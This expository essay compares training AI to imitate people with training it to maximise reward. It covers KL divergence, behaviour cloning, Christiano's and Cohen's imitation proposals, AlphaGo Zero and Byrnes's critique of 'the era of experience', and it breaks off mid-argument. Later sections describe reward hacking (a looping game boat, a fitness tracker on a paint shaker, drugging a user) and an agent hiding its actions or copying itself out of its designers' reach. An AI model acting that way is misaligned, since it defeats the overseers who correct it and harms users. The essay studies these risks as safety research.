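# Human-likeness as an objective for AI behaviour: imitating people versus optimising reward

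## The two objectives and what "human-like" can mean

An AI system can learn to behave by copying people or by pursuing a score. When it copies people, its objective is human-likeness, so it should come as close as possible to what people would do in the same situation. A system that pursues a score aims for a result, whether or not any person would have acted that way. A third approach treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want and has the system pursue that. Engineers have used all three on robots, cars and language models, often in combination, and researchers disagree about which a very capable system should follow.

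### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems using rewards. A state is the situation the system faces, and an action is something it can do in that situation. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action, usually by giving each available action a probability. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state.

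Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. Its state includes the camera images, its speed and the posted limit, and its actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, 70% of the recorded drivers go 54 km/h and the other 30% go 50. If we ignore everything except the choice between these two speeds, the car has two possible actions.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for each objective. To maximise reward, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

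E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for the action at step t, the sum runs over the whole trip, and E is the average over the different ways the trip might go while π chooses the actions. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, training looks for the π that makes a different quantity as small as possible:

E[ KL( p(·∣s) ‖ π(·∣s) ) ]

p(·∣s) gives the probability that the demonstrator, the person in the recordings, takes each action in state s. π(·∣s) gives the system's own probabilities, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The average is now over the states the demonstrator was in, whereas in the first formula it is over the states the system reaches by its own actions.

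Only the second formula has a term for what a person would do, and it has no term for reaching a destination. Murphy recommends imitation for tasks where demonstrations exist but a good reward is hard to design. One of Murphy's examples is driving, to which Pomerleau applied imitation in 1989.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes it as the information lost when a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. For each action, take the natural logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, then average the results with P's probabilities as the weights:

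KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose drivers choose 54 km/h with probability 0.7 and 50 km/h with probability 0.3 (distribution P), while a car chooses the same speeds with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 (distribution Q). The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. For a car that chooses each speed with probability 0.5, it is 0.082, so that car imitates the drivers less closely. Santana does the same calculation for a robot's obstacle detector.

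Swapping P and Q changes the answer, because it changes which distribution supplies the weights. For near-copies the change is tiny. For others it is enormous:

| The car's policy | KL(drivers ‖ car), "forward" | KL(car ‖ drivers), "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| 54 with probability 0.6, 50 with 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 54 or 50 on a coin toss | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Always 54 | infinite | 0.357 |
| Like the drivers 99% of the time, but 90 km/h in the other 1% | 0.010 | infinite |

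The forward direction penalises a model without limit for never doing something that people do, but barely penalises it for occasionally doing something that no person did. The reverse direction has the opposite bias. Anyone who wants a machine to "stay close to human behaviour" has to decide which kind of departure is worse. For a car on a public street, the last row of the table looks much more alarming than the third.

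*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the direction of the divergence determines whether a car crashes. A racing driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's policy is a single bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it cannot represent both habits. Minimising the forward divergence centres the curve between them, and the car drives into the obstacle. The car gets past if the learner minimises the reverse divergence, which centres the curve on one side. Ke and colleagues prefer the reverse direction for such tasks, although the car then never passes on the other side, as the driver sometimes did.

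*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that behaviour cloning uses the forward direction, and why it needs only recordings. The forward divergence has one part that depends only on the demonstrator and another that depends on the probability π gives to the actions the demonstrator took. Training cannot change the first part, so minimising the divergence means raising the probability of the recorded actions. This is ordinary prediction, so a system that predicts people well imitates them when it carries out its predictions.

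### One car, three ways to train it

The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* explains step by step how to clone a driver. A person drives while sensors record each state and the action taken in it. Supervised learning then fits a model that predicts the action from the state, and the car does what the model predicts. With the drivers above, the cloned car goes at 54 about 70% of the time, including past a school if the drivers did that. If the engineers have the car always take the most likely action instead of sampling from the probabilities, it speeds every time, because most of the drivers sped.

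The car could instead be rewarded for short trips, losing one point for every minute. A journey of 10 km takes 12 minutes at 50 km/h, a little over 11 at 54, and 6 at 100. The best policy drives at 100 if the road physically allows it, because the reward doesn't account for pedestrians, the law or the passenger's comfort. The designers can add penalties for all of these, but the car's behaviour then depends on how they are weighted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that a car with safety as its strict goal would never leave the garage.

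Inverse reinforcement learning, the main technique for inferring what the drivers care about, looks for a reward that would explain the recorded driving and then trains the car on it. Suppose it finds that the drivers value their time, dislike hard braking and hardly mind going slightly over the limit. The car might then find a quicker route and keep to 50 on it, which none of the drivers did. The recordings also fit other explanations. The drivers may have wanted to keep pace with the traffic, or they may have seldom looked at the speedometer, in which case the 54 is no evidence of what they wanted. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can lead to the same best policy.

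### What the likeness is a likeness of

The formula for imitation and the table of divergences both concern only behaviour. Two cars might drive at 54 on the same streets while one maps camera images straight to pedal pressure and the other plans ahead and forecasts what nearby drivers will do. Although their behaviour matches, at most one of them works much as a person does.

Having human-like motives is different from behaving like a human. A driver may exceed the limit to get home for dinner, out of impatience, or without noticing. A car trained to imitate that driver also speeds, but it need not have anything that corresponds to the driver's reason. A car could also share a good driver's motives, to arrive on time and hurt nobody, and still drive unlike any person, always keeping a four-second gap to the car in front.

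These distinctions matter because the benefits people hope to get from human-like AI depend on different kinds of likeness. A cyclist who wants to predict what a self-driving car will do only needs it to behave like a person. Someone who expects a human-like system to stay decent in situations nobody has recorded is relying on its motives, and human-like behaviour is only indirect evidence of those.

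Human-likeness is also different from ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level", which means getting as much right as people do, from "human-like", which includes making people's mistakes. A chess program can beat every grandmaster with moves that none of them would consider. Seeming human in conversation is largely separate from acting as a person would. A chatbot can apologise, joke and write "I" while giving advice that no human adviser would give, and a car trained to imitate human drivers can drive exactly like a person without being able to converse.

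### From the imitation game to the rational agent

The subject's history nevertheless begins with conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a clearer one, based on a game for three players. An interrogator, seated apart from a man and a woman, questions both and tries to tell from their typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He uses resemblance to people as a test in place of the question about thinking. Even if it is a good test, aiming for resemblance may still be a poor way to build a machine that thinks.

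Russell and Norvig classify approaches to AI by whether the standard of success is human performance or rationality (loosely, doing the right thing), and by whether the subject is thought or behaviour. Turing's test falls under "acting humanly". They favour "acting rationally", arguing that rationality has a precise mathematical definition and that engineers can often work back from it to a design that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the goal is to imitate people. They draw a comparison with flight, which succeeded once inventors stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics.

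They have a large reservation about the rational-agent approach, which assumes that somebody can give the machine a complete and correct objective. That assumption holds for chess, where the objective comes with the game, but they doubt that it holds for driving or for most of what people would like machines to do. If it doesn't, human behaviour has a new use as a source of information about what the objective should be.

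Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is a training method that resembles Turing's game. A classifier plays the interrogator's role, learning to tell the demonstrator's actions from the system's. The system earns reward for actions that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. This method uses reinforcement learning to imitate, so a system's objective has to be identified from what its reward measures rather than from the name of its algorithm.

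### An end, a means or a limit

People may want a system to be human-like for different reasons. The speeding car helps distinguish them because, at 54 km/h, driving like a person is different from driving well.

Human-likeness can be the goal itself. For example, a simulation of real traffic should include cars that speed the way people do, so a law-abiding car would be a defect.

Imitating people can be a means to some other objective. Engineers may copy drivers because recordings are cheap and nobody has managed to write down what good driving is. They would regard the drivers' speeding as a flaw in the data and correct it if they could, and they would stop copying drivers if another method produced better driving.

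Human-likeness can also be a limit on the pursuit of another objective. The car then earns reward for quick trips but is penalised for straying from what drivers do. It might lean towards the faster of the two speeds in the recordings and avoid 100 km/h. This approach assumes only that human driving is seldom disastrous, which is a much weaker claim than that it is good, and a more believable one for ordinary roads.

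### How a language model combines imitation and reward

Developers build current language models in stages, the first two of which train the model by imitation. The state is the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Because prediction and cloning share a formula, this is imitation of many kinds of writers rather than one chosen demonstrator. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to a smaller set of prompts with good example answers, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates it directly to behaviour cloning. The example answers need not be human. Jiang and colleagues note that when developers teach a smaller model to reason step by step, a larger model typically writes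 the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and developers adjust it to raise their reward rather than to imitate examples. The reward may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. But developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the reverse KL divergence between the model and a reference copy from before this stage, which limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. Jiang and colleagues explain the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable. It keeps the model close to human behaviour only to the extent that the first two stages made the reference copy resemble people.

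## The case for copying people

Language models are the largest systems trained to copy people, but many others came before them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) observed in *How common is imitation?* that image-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the training pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He thought that scaling up such systems was more likely to make them stop working than to make them dangerous.

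Those who defend imitation as a route to safe AI want a machine that behaves like people, so that people can foresee its worst behaviour. They value human-likeness as a means to safety, and would not need it if another training method offered the same assurance.

### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Behaviour cloning fits a model to recorded actions. Suppose there are ten records from the street with the 50 km/h limit, with a driver going 54 in seven of them and 50 in the other three. The engineers choose a model, usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

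Training looks for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible:

L = − Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ∣sᵢ)

The sum runs over the records, and π(aᵢ∣sᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the action the person took. If the model assigns probability q to 54 km/h, the loss on the ten records is −7 ln q − 3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 6.93 for a coin toss (q = 0.5) and reaches its minimum of 6.11 at q = 0.7, the fraction of records in which the driver chose 54 km/h. The gap of 0.82 is 0.082 per record, which equals the divergence between these drivers and a coin-tossing car.

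With thousands of streets and millions of parameters, nobody can solve for the minimum directly. The computer takes a record, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of the recorded action, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise that probability. After many passes through the records, the engineers stop the training, and the car drives using the resulting policy.

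No step of this training uses the outcome of an action. The car never tries a manoeuvre to see whether it works, so training cannot reward it for discovering a trick. The drawback is that small errors can carry the car into states that no record covers.

### The copycat

Christiano states the safety argument plainly in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from a blog on AI control. A "copycat" is a system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its great advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It will not make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. This rules out most catastrophes, and the reasoning is easier to follow than that behind most proposals about advanced AI.

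The essay's title reveals Christiano's conclusion, but he first defends the idea against three objections he considers weaker than they look.

One objection to copying people is that no person is ever in the AI's situation. For example, a robot arm has joints and motors instead of its user's hands. Christiano's answer is to have the user operate the arm remotely, through the same channel that the AI will use, so that the records contain exactly the kind of output the AI has to produce. The user may see things that the arm's sensors miss, which makes the user's actions harder to predict, but the system can still learn what the user would probably do given what the sensors show.

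People may also be bad at the task. Robots already make movements that nobody could steer by hand, and the gap will grow. For such tasks, Christiano proposes copying a person who has help from an AI. One system learns basic motions, the person uses it to string motions together, and a second system learns from what the two do together. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he suggests that demonstrators with this help could far exceed unaided human ability, though he leaves open whether the method can use all of an AI's capabilities.

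The last objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve the person's problem. Christiano replies that a predictor may use any tool that helps. For example, if the user would plan a route, a route-planning algorithm is a good way to guess which one they would pick.

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, proposed a far more ambitious version in a forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?* In his plan, a household of contented people responds to the text, images and video shown on a computer, taking turns so that each can rest, and a learner copies their keystrokes. Developers then run many copies of the learner, much faster than people think, and use them to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI. Cohen was unsure how many copies the plan would need, but thought 7 billion would certainly be enough and 1,000 might be.

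### Why a good imitation of people would spare them

Cohen later developed the intuition behind the copycat into an argument about extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025). Its premises are that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people very badly on both counts. A very capable imitation learner is assumed to imitate people well, so it would very likely do neither.

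As an AI trained to imitate people becomes more capable, it resembles them more closely. The usual worry about capability applies to training that rewards results, because a more capable system is better at finding results its designers failed to rule out. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitators. They also reply to six arguments that something dangerous could arise inside an imitator.

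The draft drew sharp replies when Grilo (2024) posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but rejected the reasoning. Barnett argued that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is no evidence of what a person with that ability would choose. Grilo answered that most people lose interest in further wealth and power well before that point. For example, someone who receives 10 million dollars does not usually start taking risks to reach 10 trillion. Barnett thought that more than a tenth of people would take the 10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could. Geoffrey Miller objected to the other premise, arguing that some people do want humanity to die out and that an AI imitating one of them would not be reassuring.

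Miller's objection is easier to answer, because developers choose whom to copy. Barnett's is more serious, because the historical record covers people with human speed, human lifespans and one body each, and no demonstrator has been in the position of a thousand fast copies of a person. That leaves the premise that few people would accept extinction. Barnett was also fairly confident of this, but the premise is about what people want, which records of their behaviour show only indirectly.

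### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

An imitator does well where it has plenty of records, so a natural safeguard is to have it consult the person everywhere else. In the discussion of the household proposal, Cohen suggested that the learner hand over the decision whenever it expected to learn more than a set amount from the household's choice. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops a different rule for when to ask and proves guarantees for it.

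Most earlier theory assumed that the world restarts, as it would for a learner driver who got a new car after every crash. A sales representative who emails clients has no such restart, because a relationship with a client can't be reset. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and allow both the world and the demonstrator's behaviour to depend on the entire history so far.

Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight that says how plausible it is before any evidence. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It keeps in play every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action it then takes the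 lowest probability that any model still in play assigns to it:

π_imitator(a) = min π′(a), over the models π′ in play

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

The imitator asks only when the models still under consideration disagree. Suppose there are two such models of a driver. One gives 54 km/h a probability of 0.7 and 50 km/h a probability of 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator picks 54 with probability 0.5, picks 50 with probability 0.3, and asks in the remaining 20% of cases. If there is also a third model, in which the driver never exceeds the speed limit, the imitator never picks 54 without asking, and it asks 70% of the time.

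Taking the minimum guarantees that the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the models being considered. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the imitator has zero probability of taking it on its own.

Two theorems say how much this costs and how often it holds. Write w for the prior weight of the true model and |A| for the number of possible actions. The true model stays in play for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The requests for help satisfy

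E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The left side sums the cube of the probability of asking over an infinite future. Because the total is finite, this probability must approach zero, although the requests may never stop. Further results show that the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. If the world also responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, the reverse KL divergence from the imitator's history to the demonstrator's grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), more slowly than time t itself. Reverse KL divergence penalises the imitator for doing things that no person does.

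Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agent with three clients. For each restaurant booking, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. A client quits once the evidence is 100 to 1 that somebody is using the wrong probabilities. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run. Three steps in eight call for a booking, so it asked on roughly 4% of bookings.

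The most important theorem for safety puts an upper limit on the probability of a disaster under the imitator, provided the disaster would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The limit shrinks to zero as the demonstrator's probability of disaster does, but very slowly. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and α is 1 in 100,000, so that the true model stays in play with probability at least 99%. The limit is then above 1, which excludes nothing, unless the demonstrator's own probability of disaster is below 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Having the demonstrator act alone for a while first usually raises the true model's weight, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. But even with a weight of one half and the same 99%, the disaster would have to be rarer than 1 in 10 to the power of 400. So the theorem protects against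 things the demonstrator would never do, but gives almost no protection against things the demonstrator would do once in a billion times. The toy agent did much better than its bound, and real imitators might too.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness. Their approach depends on the true demonstrator being one of the models on the list, which is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. They leave open what happens when the best model on the list is only close to the demonstrator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern about imperfect prediction to systems that pursue reward while a penalty keeps them near a trusted policy.

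### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's main objection to the copycat concerns cases where that assumption fails and the machine cannot match the person. *Against mimicry* describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but needs 10 seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does.

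Treat each trial as a single action with three possible outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot has no fast stack available, so it can only divide its probability between the other two. If it always fails, its reverse KL divergence from the person is

KL(robot ‖ human) = 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because it does something the person never does. Other measures are less lopsided. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and halves the result, so it runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. Another measure is how often the robot and the person would get the same outcome in separate trials.

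| The robot's policy | KL(robot ‖ human) | Total variation distance | Chance of the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | infinite | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | 1 | 0% |

No measure in the table ranks the robot that always does the job first, and two rank the robot that never does it above all others. Total variation gives the same score to every robot that fails at least 5% of the time, so a useful robot can score as well as a useless one but no better.

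Ordinary behaviour cloning uses the forward divergence and has the same problem. A hundred demonstrations contain about 95 fast stacks, five collapses and no slow stacks. Suppose the robot's network is too crude to give the fast stack more than a 1% probability. Giving any of the remaining 99% to the slow stack does not reduce the loss, because no demonstration contains one. The loss is lowest when all of that 99% goes to collapsing.

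The person wants the robot to stack slowly, but never stacks that way themselves. A machine that copies people imperfectly may not deliver what copying promises, and in a case like this one, its user wouldn't want it to.

Christiano gives a second example in the essay on apprenticeship learning. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. A classifier trained to distinguish the person from the machine may learn that any player who collects a star is human. The machine then keeps trying to collect stars and ends with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the person in some other way.

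Cohen replied to the block example in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* He granted that a poor predictor, or one with too few records, could fail like this, but held that a good one will learn every human skill it is able to learn. He said that complaining that it should simply get the task done amounts to wishing for safe general AI. His reply works for a robot that would master the fast stack with more data, but not for one that never will, because imitating the person would only teach that robot to drop the blocks.

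Remote control solves part of the problem. If the arm's motors are slow, a person steering it will be slow too, and the recorded stacking will reflect that. Remote control doesn't help when the network can't learn to do what the person does. Christiano's own plan for surpassing human ability is likely to widen that gap, because a person with an AI's help is harder to copy than a person without one.

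### Repairs

One could instead measure likeness only by whether the blocks end up stacked. The robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time would then be a perfect match. But deciding that success matters and speed doesn't is already a judgement about what the person is trying to achieve.

A repair that stays closer to imitation is to have the person adapt to the machine. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, Christiano has the AI try to fool a classifier into taking it for the person, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. The person also tries to pass for the AI, but must complete the task every time. A person stacking blocks would learn to take 10 seconds, giving the robot a success it could copy. Only the person pursues results, which preserves much of imitation's appeal. The method works only if the person and the AI share some way of doing the task. It would fail, for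 example, if they had to cross a room and the person could only walk while the machine could only crawl.

Christiano thinks the most obvious response is to fall back on maximisation, and when he wrote *Against mimicry* he thought it was the only one that anyone really understood. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes one such system, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If the overseer would give a slow stack 0.9 and a collapse 0.1, the robot stacks slowly, even though the overseer would have been faster.

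The overseer rates the action itself, so the system has no incentive to pursue a distant outcome by means the overseer would dislike. This also limits what the system can do. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano proposes improving the overseer with more time per decision, better tools and help from other AI systems. He expects mistakes to be mild, since an overseer who rates carelessly gets a careless assistant rather than one that secretly works against its users, as a machine with a carelessly written goal may.

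The overseer's rating scale still has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the system is driving towards a bridge to which it assigns a 1% chance of collapsing, and it assumes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the system crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −100 to a fatal crossing, the expected rating of crossing falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the system takes the detour.

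A system that seeks the highest rating may also find actions that only look good. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano lists a proposal built to be misunderstood, an argument that exploits human weaknesses, and an action that compromises the overseer's computer when viewed. He thinks helpers could catch most of these, particularly if weaker AI systems screen each proposal before the overseer sees it. He is less sure that anyone could build a capable system of this kind without goal-directed reasoning appearing inside it. Later researchers turned the idea into a training method called MONA, which rewards each step according to an overseer's approval of that step. Daniel Filan explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025) that a system that tampers with its reward has to take early steps that only bring reward later, and under MONA those steps go unrewarded unless the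 overseer happens to approve of them.

The robot can also maximise at the level of outcomes. In inverse reinforcement learning, it would infer from the demonstrations that the person wants the blocks stacked, then stack them however it can. Either way, the robot succeeds because its objective is no longer to resemble the person, and its safety now depends on the quality of the score it maximises.

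## The case for maximising reward

The block-stacking robot needed a score because it was worse at the task than the person it copied. Another reason to stop copying people is that a machine could become better than them. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is reaching that point. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They expect the most capable systems to learn mainly from experience, the data a system generates by acting and observing the results. Human data may get such a system started, but the aim is not to make it resemble people.

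### What a copy of people would miss

Part of the argument is that human data is limited. Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. Existing text also doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

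Human judgement also limits what a system can learn. When an expert scores an answer by reading it, the score reflects the result the expert expects, which may differ from what would happen. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". A system trained on such scores can't discover a strategy its raters don't appreciate, because they mark it down. Christiano's approval-directed chess program has the same limit, since it plays the moves its overseer likes. Christiano saw this as part of what made the design safe, whereas Silver and Sutton see it as a reason to use a different reward.

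A system trained to imitate people also learns the mistaken beliefs of their time. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago, and suggest it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things. One trained 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

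The example also supports imitation, because people made those advances, and a machine that copied how people investigate, as well as what they had concluded, might have made them too. Sutton doubts that imitation explains even how people learn. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children begin by copying others. Sutton answered that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any example to follow.

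### Go with and without human games

The best early evidence for learning without human examples came from Go. Early versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, skipped the imitation and started with only the rules.

Its neural network has two outputs for each position. One is a probability p(a) for every possible move a. The other is v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before moving, the program uses both to explore how the game might continue, which gives it better move probabilities, q(a). When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss for each position:

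L = (z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) ln p(a)

A further small term discourages large parameters. The sum has the same form as the loss in behaviour cloning, but the demonstrations come from the program's own search, and no term refers to human play. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns to imitate a slightly stronger version of itself and to forecast the results of its games.

DeepMind's researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It predicted about 54% of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from random moves, and it ended up much stronger. It was also better at forecasting which of two professionals would win.

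*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017) reported that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same design and learning algorithm, but had started from human games and kept some hand-built features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 to 11.

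Go suits reward maximisation unusually well because it has three features that driving and medicine lack: the rules determine who has won, a computer can play millions of games, and there is no way to win that the designers would regret.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, which come from the environment and measure the consequences of a system's actions. Examples include an exam result, an error rate or a measurement of carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded rewards, for instance by reporting that a cake was good after eating it. An expert's approval of the recipe is not grounded, because the expert is judging the cake before anyone has eaten it.

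Silver and Sutton suggest that even one reward signal might produce broad ability, because a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) had already proposed that maximising reward could account for perception, language and social intelligence. But a system that pursues only one signal is of little use as a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way for the user to steer it.

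In their sketch, a neural network works out the reward from the system's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the combination. In a simplified version with signals xᵢ and weights wᵢ, learning happens at two levels:

- The agent looks for the policy π that maximises E[ Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(t) ], the total of the weighted signals over time.
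- The feedback moves the weights towards those whose agent leaves the user most satisfied.

A little human data could then guide much more learning that involves no humans. Silver and Sutton also see being able to change the reward as a safety feature. A company that set its system to make paperclips could change the reward when people grew worried, long before the system used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another when they notice someone gaming those goals, but add that it does not guarantee alignment.

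### Reward hacking, and why feedback may not cure it

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The standard case is a boat in the video game *CoastRunners*. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the race course. The boat drove in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets that kept reappearing, while catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

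The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the two-level proposal does not solve this problem. Suppose the fitness assistant earns one point per 1,000 steps on the user's tracker and one per hour of sleep. A day with 10,000 steps and 7.5 hours of sleep earns 17.5 points. Byrnes points out that the assistant could instead attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If that registers 100,000 steps, the day earns 107.5 points with the same sleep.

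The user complains, and the feedback cuts the weight on steps to a tenth. The paint shaker still earns more than the honest day, 17.5 to 8.5. If the feedback cuts the weight to zero, only sleep counts, and the assistant does best by drugging the user. Byrnes argues more generally that if every combination of the signals leads to bad behaviour when a capable agent maximises it, a clever method for choosing among the combinations doesn't help. Having the agent maximise the user's satisfaction directly would give it a reason to manipulate the user or force them to report that they are happy.

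An engineer would reply that somebody will notice the paint shaker and fix it. Byrnes agrees, and expects that switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again will work for a long time and make a lot of money. This stops working when the system plans well enough to treat the engineers as an obstacle. A system that expects its designers to change its goal has a reason to hide what it is doing, or to copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

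A second difficulty would remain even if the reward were right. Agents of this kind judge a plan by a learned estimate of future reward, since the reward itself arrives only after they act. That estimate can be wrong in situations the agent has never met. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking it would be intensely rewarding, but the person's present values rule it out, so they never experience the reward that would change those values. This is good for people, but it means that a machine designer who specifies the correct reward may still not get an agent that pursues what the reward measures. If the agent's mistaken plan is to escape, the reward arrives too late to correct it.

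Byrnes gives examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward someone writes down, but he hasn't proved that every reward function fails. He also admits that he is guessing how the two-level scheme works from a brief description. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that a system attentive to human distress might be safer than today's, but did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes's argument succeeds as a criticism of the published sketch, because Silver and Sutton don't explain what would stop a capable agent from interfering with the feedback. Byrnes thinks a better reward probably exists, since some people are both very capable and kind.

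### The 2026 dilemma

Byrnes, who does not defend human-likeness as a route to powerful AI systems, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such systems will be reinforcement learning agents. He also agrees that today's language models get most of their ability from human data and that going far beyond that data will probably take long-term goals, so he finds MONA, which rewards each step by an overseer's approval, too limiting. He disagrees with them about whether anyone knows how to make the resulting agents care about people.

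*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) uses these premises to pose a dilemma about artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are realistic.

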